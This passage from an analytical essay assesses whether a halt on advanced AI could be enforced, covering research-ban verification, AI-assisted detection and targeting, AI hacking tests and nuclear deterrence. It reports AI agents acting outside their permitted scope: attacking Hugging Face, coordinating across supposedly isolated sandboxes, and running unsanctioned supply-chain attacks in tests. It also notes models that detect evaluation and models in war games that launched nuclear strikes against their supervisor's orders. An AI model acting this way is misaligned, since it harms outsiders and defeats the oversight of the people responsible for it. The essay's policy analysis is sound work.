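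### Checking a ban on research

The computing power required falls as researchers discover better methods. They now publish many of these, so a covert project can use them without doing the research itself. If governments banned the research and the ban held, a secret team would still have everything already published, but it would have to make further discoveries itself. With few chips, it would also struggle to confirm that they worked at full scale.

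If criminalising the research left a tenth of the present effort, the top of Scher's guessed range, and progress slowed in proportion, the two years in the example would become about 21, and the seven to ten months would become six to eight years. These figures are illustrative. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing nine-tenths of them might slow progress by less than nine-tenths. A single large discovery could also remove years of the margin at once.

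Scher is most hopeful that inspectors could check such a ban at well-known organisations, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. An AI system could screen their code and report only apparent violations, which would protect trade secrets. Software could also screen the questions people ask AI models for forbidden research. Companies already screen for other prohibited uses, but Scher expects it to be much harder to convince foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything.

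One of Scher's better ideas is for inspectors to review every training run on the large, declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might find an improvement using a few chips and then want a big cluster to exploit it. If it used a declared one, the unfamiliar method would show that somebody had broken the ban. The check fails if the team has its own large hidden cluster.

Inspectors could also test finished models for unexplained improvements. Scher warns that developers can't yet predict how capable a model will be from what went into it, and that newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested. He therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of secret development.

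Covert research is much harder to detect. Half of the innovations Scher mentions used fewer than eight H100-equivalents and around 10²¹ FLOP each. MIRI's treaty would allow anyone to use ten times that much compute in a training run without permission, and it would not cover clusters that small. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all. The controls on chips would therefore do little to help enforce the ban on research.

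The remaining methods are mostly police work and spying. Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as the best means of finding secret projects, and suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. He also recommends international search warrants, since researchers usually write down their ideas and results. Member states could borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any party demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, with no right of refusal. No state has ever used that power, so there is no record to show whether a government with something to hide would let inspectors in.

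Secret data centres worry Scher most. At present, a team needs both chips and rare experts, and the experts can expose the project by defecting, boasting or accepting the wrong job offer. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a hidden data centre might be enough. Scher is uncertain how easy it would be to verify a research ban. His reasons for optimism mostly concern known companies, while many of his reasons for pessimism concern governments acting in secret, where an enforcing power would need the most help.

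### What AI adds to the search

AI can already do several parts of the search, and it is good at sorting images. Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, describes how radar satellites repeatedly follow the same path while software compares images from different dates. With AI, analysts studying nuclear sites can see changes too small for the eye to notice. The same technique might pick up the construction of a data centre, though it detects only that something has moved, and an analyst would still have to work out why.

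AI could also compare sales records, building permits, company accounts and electricity bills to look for chips that left a factory and never arrived anywhere. It could translate intercepted messages as soon as they came in. On 10 September 2001 the US National Security Agency intercepted two Arabic messages that hinted at an event the next day, but didn't translate them until 12 September. Officials later said the messages were too vague to have prevented the attacks, so faster translation alone might not have helped. Current AI can easily do both tasks, so an enforcing power wouldn't need a dangerous system for them.

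Clymer's result shows what a classifier can recognise, but not how much better it does than an experienced analyst with the same pictures. There appears to be no published comparison of how well people find secret AI projects with and without AI, and no trial against a team actively hiding one. Claims that AI would make a halt enforceable by finding secret projects are therefore conjecture, even though the individual tools exist.

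People hiding a project could use AI too. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood the world with disinformation and noise, so human sources will become more important. This fits Scher's preference for whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Relying on human sources would also make the search harder to automate, because an informant has to decide to trust someone.

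Better image sorting doesn't eliminate false alarms. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. If a program examined all of them and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand, it would flag about 5,900, mostly hospitals, cold-storage warehouses and ordinary offices. Checking other records might cut the list to a few hundred. American inspectors could visit those with a warrant, but in a country that refused inspections, analysts couldn't check the sites in person.

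## How capable and autonomous the enforcing AI must be

Most of the work of enforcement remains after a program flags suspicious buildings. Officials have to decide which ones to act against, and then hack the banned project's computers or bomb the site. If a great power is protecting the project, they may also have to deal with that country's armed forces. Turchin hoped that narrow AI could do all of this, whereas Yudkowsky thinks any AI able to finish the work would be too dangerous to build. Events in 2026 provided a good deal of evidence about the easier tasks but almost none about the hardest.

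The table lists four jobs in order of difficulty. Autonomy has its own column because a job can require a highly capable AI even when people make every decision.

| Job | What the AI must do | Does it need agentic AI? | Best evidence from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting images and records | Recognise objects and spot mismatches in huge amounts of data | No | Demonstrated: armed forces and spy agencies use it routinely |
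| Helping people choose targets | Combine many sources, rank targets and match weapons to them | No, though speed squeezes out human checks | Demonstrated: the American campaign against Iran |
| Breaking into computer networks | Find unknown flaws and adapt for hours to what it meets | Not always, but more so against alert defenders | Demonstrated on simulated networks, and unintentionally against real companies |
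| Planning a campaign that disarms a major power | Track all its forces and out-think its commanders | Probably | Conjectured: no public test of the skill |

### Sorting images and records

Armed forces used to collect far more pictures than anyone could look at. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, a Maxar executive said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day's images from the company's satellites. Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, says analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The system, built mainly by the software company Palantir, now puts the data on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and people check the labels.

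An enforcing power could search for data centres in the same way, with analysts studying the buildings that the software flagged. The software never has to choose its own actions, and its mistakes do little harm as long as a person checks each flagged building before anybody acts. Data centres also do not move, so the analysts can spend a week on each one.

However, Maven now also uses Claude, a general-purpose model that lets analysts ask questions in ordinary words and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited image recognition with making targeting ten times faster, and language models with a further fivefold gain. If that is roughly right, image recognition, the narrow part, still provides most of the benefit. The enforcing power could also keep the language models under a halt.

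### Helping people choose targets

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within the first week, according to US Central Command figures in Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, called this nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

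In the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven, the operator picks a target that the software has marked. The software then compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and the operator orders the attack and watches the result. In Iran, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Cooper said that people always decided what to shoot and when, and that AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds (DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*).

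It isn't clear how much of the pace was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but the pace also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven had performed. US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 are a better measure, because about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. An exercise is easier than a war, but that probably doesn't account for the whole hundredfold reduction in staff.

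An enforcing power would probably gain less from AI-assisted targeting than the US Air Force did. It might need to destroy dozens of sites instead of thousands, and anyone with accurate weapons can hit a large building at a known address. On 1 March drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, according to Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare*. AI-assisted targeting would matter more for first getting past a country's air defences.

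The war also showed how such a system can go wrong. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, while the Arms Control Association gives more than 170. The building had once been part of a military complex, and journalists attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, so outsiders can't tell how much the software was at fault.

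An enforcer could easily repeat this mistake. A building with the cooling equipment of a 1,000-chip cluster may well be a hospital, and an old record may describe it wrongly. There is also no good evidence that AI makes targeting more careful. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early AI-assisted American strikes in Somalia, found no sign that the technology had reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose after its introduction, though that alone doesn't prove the software caused the rise. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that copies current practice can make the same errors faster.

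### Breaking into computer networks

An enforcing power that couldn't send inspectors might hack into a suspected project to see what it was training, or to sabotage it. Spy agencies already use skilled people for this. In 2026, AI systems began doing the whole job in tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can take control of them. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. By May, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at that attack and 3 of 10 on a simulated industrial control system, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

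AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

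The researchers gave the models a goal but no guidance on how to reach it. The models made guesses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No security team was watching, the network was small and had no real users, and AISI had switched off some of its protections for technical reasons. A setup mistake also let the models start closer to their goal than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results didn't prove that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-protected organisation (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he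 thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

OpenAI had reached a similar judgement three months earlier. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the company's highest cyber rating, "Critical", which no earlier model had received. A model earns this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, so the rating had a drawback for the company, even though companies may be tempted to exaggerate what their products can do.

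*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of the model on real software and hardware by Irregular, an outside security company. Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

A covert project run by a state is more likely to resemble the Elite challenges than Zero Energy. Its defenders would be alert, and they could disconnect the computers from the internet, as Iran did at the enrichment plant that Stuxnet attacked. Stuxnet still got in, reportedly with human help. So the evidence suggests AI could spy on companies and poorly defended governments, but there is little evidence on whether it could spy on the best-protected targets.

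Current limits on what AI can do alone may not last. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February was doubling in under five, with faster gains since. Doubling every five months makes the tasks about five times longer each year.

### Disarming a major power

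Nobody has publicly tested an AI on planning a campaign to disarm a major power. The planner would need to know where the enemy's missiles, submarines and commanders were, arrange to hit nearly all of them at once, and revise the plan as the survivors responded.

The Iran campaign gives some idea of the difficulty. Less than two weeks into the war, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said Iranian ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90% and drone attacks by 83%. By July, Cooper had reportedly told his superiors that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet O'Connor reported in late November that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Iran had no nuclear weapons and faced two much stronger air forces with the best targeting software available. Against a nuclear power, the missiles that survived could destroy cities.

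*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two studies of how language models behave when they play national leaders. In the first, from 2024, each model chose actions for a country, from trade deals to nuclear strikes, and another model worked out the consequences. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The second, from 2025, tested twelve newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not eliminate this behaviour.

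Both studies test judgement in a role-play rather than skill at planning a war, and the models they used are now old. The studies are weak evidence, but they give no reason to put an AI in charge of a nuclear crisis.

People could do the planning themselves and use AI for parts of it, such as tracking ships. But Turchin's idea only works if the AI finds a winning plan that both sides' planners had missed, and officers who couldn't have found the plan might not be able to check it either. Once fighting began, they would also have to approve changes faster than they could understand them. Yudkowsky fears this kind of AI planner. Both his case for the danger and the case that a safe system could win such a war are conjecture.

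### Whether useful means dangerous

Image sorting and target selection are counterexamples to the claim that any AI useful for enforcement must be dangerous. Maven changed how the United States fights, and there is no sign that it pursued aims of its own. American forces, by all accounts, carried out the strike that killed people in Minab in the ordinary way. A tyrant could do terrible things with such a system, but a halt is meant to prevent a different danger.

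The claim has more support in cyber operations, because agents taking cyber tests in 2026 repeatedly acted outside their permitted scope. The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

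Other organisations had similar incidents, including AISI, which has published a report on one in its own testing. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected outsiders. Its writer runs a security company and has an interest in alarm. His estimate that the true number exceeds 80 is his own tally, but the 30 come from the developers themselves.

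OpenAI says it has made progress in stopping its models from attacking systems outside their assigned tasks. It gave them extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside its scope more often than Sol did. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

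The two results could both be correct, because the models faced different temptations in each test. An enforcer therefore can't assume that an AI that behaves well in one setting will behave well in another, and nobody can reproduce a foreign network beforehand to test the AI there. If an agent sent to inspect a Chinese data centre strayed into a military system, officials in Beijing couldn't tell that it had exceeded its orders.

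These incidents fit Soares's version of the argument better than Yudkowsky's. Soares argued that any plan good enough to force an outcome will include ways around obstacles, and an agent that attacks a company to learn about its own test looks a lot like a small example. But the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks with bad judgement about the limits. They weren't trying to seize power, and people stopped them. Present systems are therefore dangerous in that they damage things nobody told them to touch. Whether more capable ones would be dangerous in Yudkowsky's sense remains open.

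A halt would also make it hard for the enforcing power to keep an advantage in cyber operations. The models that solved Zero Energy are general-purpose, and AISI's tests include no example of a narrow system that can do the same. The enforcing power could keep using these models under a halt, but so could everyone else. Haigh expects freely downloadable models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, citing AISI's finding that they trail the best models by four to six months. A covert project could then use the same kind of model to find and repair its own weaknesses. To stay ahead, the enforcing power would need a better system than any that exists, which the halt forbids. This is less of a problem for image sorting, because a large building's heat and electricity use don't depend on which model its owner has.

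### Where a person can decide each step

Analysts looking for data centres can take their time, and officials deciding whether to strike one usually can too. The war in Iran moved much faster. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so ten teams sharing the work equally would each have had about 14 minutes per target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that officers have very little time to check that a target is legitimate, and that mistakes will follow.

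Nobody forced the Pentagon to automate its decisions, and formally it didn't, but people had less time for each one. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that armed forces may trade human consideration for speed as AI tools become normal. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts have to know when to question the machine's recommendations. Questioning them takes time, which a commander trying to strike before the enemy can react is reluctant to give.

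Breakout, a rush to train a banned model before anyone can intervene, would put the most pressure on enforcers to act quickly. Under MIRI's treaty, more than a week could pass between a complaint and an inspection, while 10,000 H100s could pass the training limit in under three days. But a run that barely passed the limit wouldn't produce superintelligence, and assembling the chips would have taken months, so earlier warning would help more than letting software order a strike.

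Hacking is harder to supervise, though staff time isn't the main reason. Suppose an agency inspected 1,000 networks, each as difficult as Zero Energy, with one person watching each run. At 15.4 hours a run, that would take about 15,400 hours, or a year's work for about nine people, whom the NSA could spare.

A human supervisor might not understand what the AI was doing. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Much of that was probably the model rereading its own notes, but nobody could follow it all as it happened. The supervisor would see a proposed command and have to guess its purpose. If the method was new, as some of those in Zero Energy were, experience wouldn't help much. And if the target had an alert security team, waiting for approval could give the defenders time to respond. AISI didn't measure how well the models work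 with a human attacker, so nobody outside the agencies knows how much supervision would reduce the chance of success.

An agency might compromise by having people decide only which network the agent enters and what it may damage, and letting it do the rest alone. This is sensible, but it relies on the agent staying within its limits, which the agents in the 2026 incidents failed to do. OpenAI's production monitoring, which can stop a model that seems to be exceeding its authority, might catch some such failures, but it would need to work on classified missions, against opponents trying to confuse it.

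Governments and AI companies also disagree about how much autonomy to allow. Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to permit "any lawful use" of Claude and to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk", and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic is challenging the label in court. Other companies have agreed to supply their models for classified networks, so a state that wanted AI agents to enforce a halt could probably find a supplier even if one company refused.

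### Whether others would believe a limited enforcer

An enforcing power could use AI only to find sites and choose targets, and leave the rest to people. This would avoid most of the danger, but a threat to attack works only if the other side expects the attack to succeed.

Companies and weak states have good reason to believe such an enforcer's threats. The United States has shown that it can find and destroy thousands of targets in a country that is trying to hide them. But Iran's leaders refused to give in, even after the first day's strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. In Feldstein's explanation, American leaders mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for victory.

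Enforcing a halt requires less than victory, though. Cooper's exhausted target list disappointed a government that wanted Iran to submit, but an enforcer that only wanted to destroy certain data centres would be nearly finished at that point. The damage would also last longer, because Iran can make its own drones, whereas hardly any country can make advanced AI chips. If the coalition also controlled the chip supply, a country that lost 10,000 chips might never replace them. The modest enforcer is therefore more plausible than the war suggests, at least for sites it has found.

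The war also hurt the people who started it. Trump and his vice-president, JD Vance, acknowledged that it had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November midterm elections. A government thinking of cheating might conclude that no American president would want to start another such war, and certainly not every few years for decades. Better software would do little to deter cheating, but better detection might, because a government that expects its project to be found half-built has less to gain by trying.

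A limited enforcer could not credibly threaten to disarm a great power. It could only threaten to hit particular sites, and it would have to accept the risk of war.

Even if the enforcer were limited, rivals might not believe it. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors once measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. They say AI has no equivalent test that experts on all sides would accept. Maven ranks targets from any list its operators give it, so a Chinese officer looking at the software would have to guess whether that list held data centres or missile silos.

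## Whether a nuclear-armed rival can be coerced

China, Russia and North Korea could respond to an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iran could not do when the United States bombed it in 2026. A government that wanted to stop an AI project in one of those three countries would have to consider the risk of nuclear retaliation against its own cities. States have attacked weapons programmes in countries without nuclear weapons often enough to leave a record, but the evidence on coercing nuclear-armed countries consists mostly of theory, a few crises and some models.

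### The record against states without nuclear weapons

| Attack | What it destroyed | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli airstrike on Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | A French-built reactor that hadn't started running | Disputed: from nothing to several years | Began a secret programme to enrich uranium |
| Israeli airstrike on Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor | Apparently permanent | Cleared the site and denied it had held a reactor |
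| Stuxnet computer worm, Iran, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | 18 months to two years, according to American officials; less, according to sceptics | Installed thousands more |
| Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran, June 2025 | Most of its enrichment capacity | From a few months to two years | Shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| Israeli and American war on Iran, 2026 | Further damage to nuclear sites | No reliable public estimate | No visible rebuilding, but inspectors remain shut out |

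Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor because it feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching the reactor, so historians disagree about whether the raid delayed anything. The raid made Saddam Hussein more determined, and he hid the work. By 1991 thousands of Iraqis were working on a bomb, and inspectors learned the scale of the effort only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War.

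Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising despite Stuxnet. When Iran signed a nuclear agreement in 2015, it had about 19,000 centrifuges, and it agreed to remove some 13,000 of them in return for sanctions relief. Bargaining therefore removed about thirteen times as many centrifuges as sabotage had, at least until the United States left the agreement in 2018.

According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 2025 airstrikes destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have never seen. Iran told the agency about that plant on 12 June, the day before inspectors were due to visit. The bombing began on the 13th, so the visit never happened, and the agency still can't confirm exactly where the plant is (Weiss (2026), in *IAEA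 unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*). The inspection might have given the attackers information about the plant they had missed.

Inspectors have also lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In November 2026 the IAEA said it couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material to other uses, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. President Trump had declared Iran's programme "obliterated" after the 2025 strikes, but eight months later he went to war again and gave keeping Iran from building a nuclear weapon as one of his main reasons.

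It is hard to tell whether the bombing strengthened Iran's resolve. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the bombed sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran hasn’t attempted to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US and Israeli* (2026). Iran may have given up, or it may be waiting or working somewhere else. Only inspectors could tell which, and Iran is keeping them out.

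### What bombing an AI project would achieve

Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 showed that such sites are easy to hit. Iran was losing the air war, and both countries had modern air defences. But the attacks didn't make the United States stop bombing, which went on for about five weeks afterwards. An enforcing power's own data centres, and those of its allies, would also be exposed to retaliation from anyone it attacked.

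Syria's nuclear programme probably ended when Israel bombed its reactor in 2007 because Syria had relied on North Korean help to build it and couldn't easily replace that help. Iraq and Iran had enough engineers of their own to continue by other routes. An AI project would be like Syria's in that it would probably depend on foreign hardware, since hardly any country can make advanced chips. It would otherwise be more like Iraq's, because bombs can't destroy published methods and staff can copy a finished model to another country before an attack.

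Delaying a rival's project also achieves less for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs about as much uranium after a two-year delay as it did before, but algorithmic progress keeps reducing the computing power an AI project needs. The same work might soon fit into a site too small for satellites to spot reliably. Unless the enforcer also controlled the supply of chips, it could have to find a smaller target after each round of bombing.

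### What a second strike changes

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States protects its own with bombers, missiles in underground silos, and submarines that stay hidden for months. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that can move between hiding places.

Stanford political scientist James Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome (chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weak country that cares enough can outbid a strong one.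 North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

A country trying to enforce a halt against a nuclear power would need more than a stronger army. It would have to care more about stopping the project than the rival cared about continuing, and convince the rival of this. Or it could try to take away the rival's ability to retaliate.

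### Whether AI could take away a second strike

A state could coerce a nuclear-armed rival by destroying all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also cut the rival's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

Some strategists thought destroying a rival's nuclear arsenal was becoming easier well before the current wave of AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making nuclear arsenals more vulnerable to counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Countries have protected their weapons mainly by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, and by hiding them. More accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, and better remote sensing has made hidden weapons easier to find. Lieber and Press base their argument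 on models and on evidence about existing weapons. They advise the United States to improve its ability to destroy enemy arsenals and to avoid shrinking its own.

The argument that a rival's nuclear weapons could be found and destroyed is strongest for silos, which can't move. Submarines and mobile launchers are harder to find, but AI might help by combining data from many sensors and picking out patterns that people would miss.

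Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI-enabled surveillance and military superiority would be enough to coerce a nuclear-armed rival. They argued this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and in more detail in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Submarines are hard to find because they are quiet and seawater blocks radar. The ocean is so large and noisy that nuclear submarines have collided because neither crew knew the other was there. AI would be more useful for finding mobile missile launchers, since armed forces already have huge numbers of images to train it on. But the launchers' owners could respond cheaply, and without advanced AI, by hanging nets over roads, building decoys or driving faster.

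Cutting a rival's leaders off from their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. Winter-Levy finds cyberattacks the hardest part to assess, but an attacker couldn't test its software on the real network without seeming to start a war. Missile defence looks even less promising. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

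From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy often tracked Soviet submarines successfully because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Concealment can therefore fail for years. But the Soviet Union built quieter submarines, and the United States never became confident that it could destroy all of them at once.

Fearon also argues that a disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right in a short time, and that nobody could rehearse it against the real target. An AI might produce a precise-looking estimate of the strike's chance of success, but its operators could not check it. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the view of Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", helping the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching.

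### The case that a large lead would be enough

The best recent argument on the other side is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026). Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, accepts that a disarming strike is out of reach today, but he thinks the obstacle is cost and that AI could remove it by the mid-2030s.

One argument uses the "cost-exchange ratio", which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other spends to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI did most of the engineering and paperwork, the interceptor might cost $100,000, and the defender would spend less than the attacker. Similar savings could pay for fleets of satellites and underwater drones to search for submarines and launchers. A rival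 without such AI would still be paying the old prices for new silos and decoys.

Pimpale supports the forecast with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21–22%. He thinks most of this spending pays for mental work that AI could do. The remaining 31–51% goes on making and launching products.

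These figures fall short of the tenfold cost reduction that Pimpale's argument needs. If AI cut the cost of research and administration to nothing, the companies would still have 31–51% of their present costs, so their products would cost about a third to a half as much. To bring that down to a tenth, AI would also have to remove roughly 70–80% of the cost of production. Pimpale expects some savings there, because technicians work alongside engineers and the price of many components includes a lot of design and testing. He also thinks military products have more waste to remove than commercial ones. But a tenfold reduction is a conjecture, and his evidence supports a much smaller one.

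The programme would also take years to build, and rivals could watch the satellites go up. Pimpale admits that they could enlarge their arsenals or sabotage the leader's AI early on. China was already expanding its arsenal. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected it to double within a few years, from about 350 deployed warheads to 700.

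Timing could still favour the attacker. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI turns into military advantage faster than threatened countries can adapt. Rivals might not notice a breakthrough that only improved a government's analysis of data it already collected, which makes this possibility more worrying than a visible fleet of satellites. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) warn in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states might become able to paralyse a second strike without using nuclear weapons. They think rivals may be able to use the same technologies to restore the balance, though it isn't yet clear how.

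If superintelligence has no limits, none of these defences is safe. Fearon complains that sensible policy discussion becomes impossible if people can credit AI with any power that physics allows. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But an enforcing power that kept to the halt wouldn't have such an AI, so its plans can't depend on one.

### Why a small chance of retaliation is enough

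The table shows how likely it is that at least one of a rival's nuclear weapons would survive an attack meant to destroy them all, assuming each weapon is a separate target.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance that at least one of 300 survives | Chance that at least one of 700 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 99% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 26% | 50% |
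| 99.99% | 3% | 7% |

The calculation is only an illustration. Several warheads often share a missile or submarine, so there would be fewer targets, but each one that survived might destroy several cities. The calculation also assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but one mistake, such as mislabelling a type of decoy, could spare many weapons at once. The attacker might then face dozens of warheads when its planners had expected none.

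Strategists disagree about how much a partly successful first strike would be worth. Many academics think that if a few warheads can still get through, it hardly matters how many the attacker destroyed. The US government has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, AI that improved a first strike without perfecting it could make American threats somewhat more believable. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, takes an intermediate position, arguing that a large technological lead might make a first strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

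These odds may be less of a deterrent to people who fear extinction. If a rival's project had a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 800 million lives, far more than the expected loss from a 26% chance of losing a city. This is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's willingness to risk a nuclear exchange. But the 10% is a guess, the attack would kill people in the target country, and it would remove the danger only if the rival couldn't start again. Leaders may also not believe that AI could cause such a disaster, and Winter-Levy points out that governments know what nuclear war looks like but are much less sure what losing a race to AGI would be like.

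A threat fails if the rival doubts it will be carried out. In 1957 Henry Kissinger argued that nobody would believe a threat of all-out nuclear war because the risk of catastrophe was so high (Ferguson, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). A nuclear-armed rival would likewise doubt that a US president would risk the destruction of New York to close a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

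### Threats that a rival would believe

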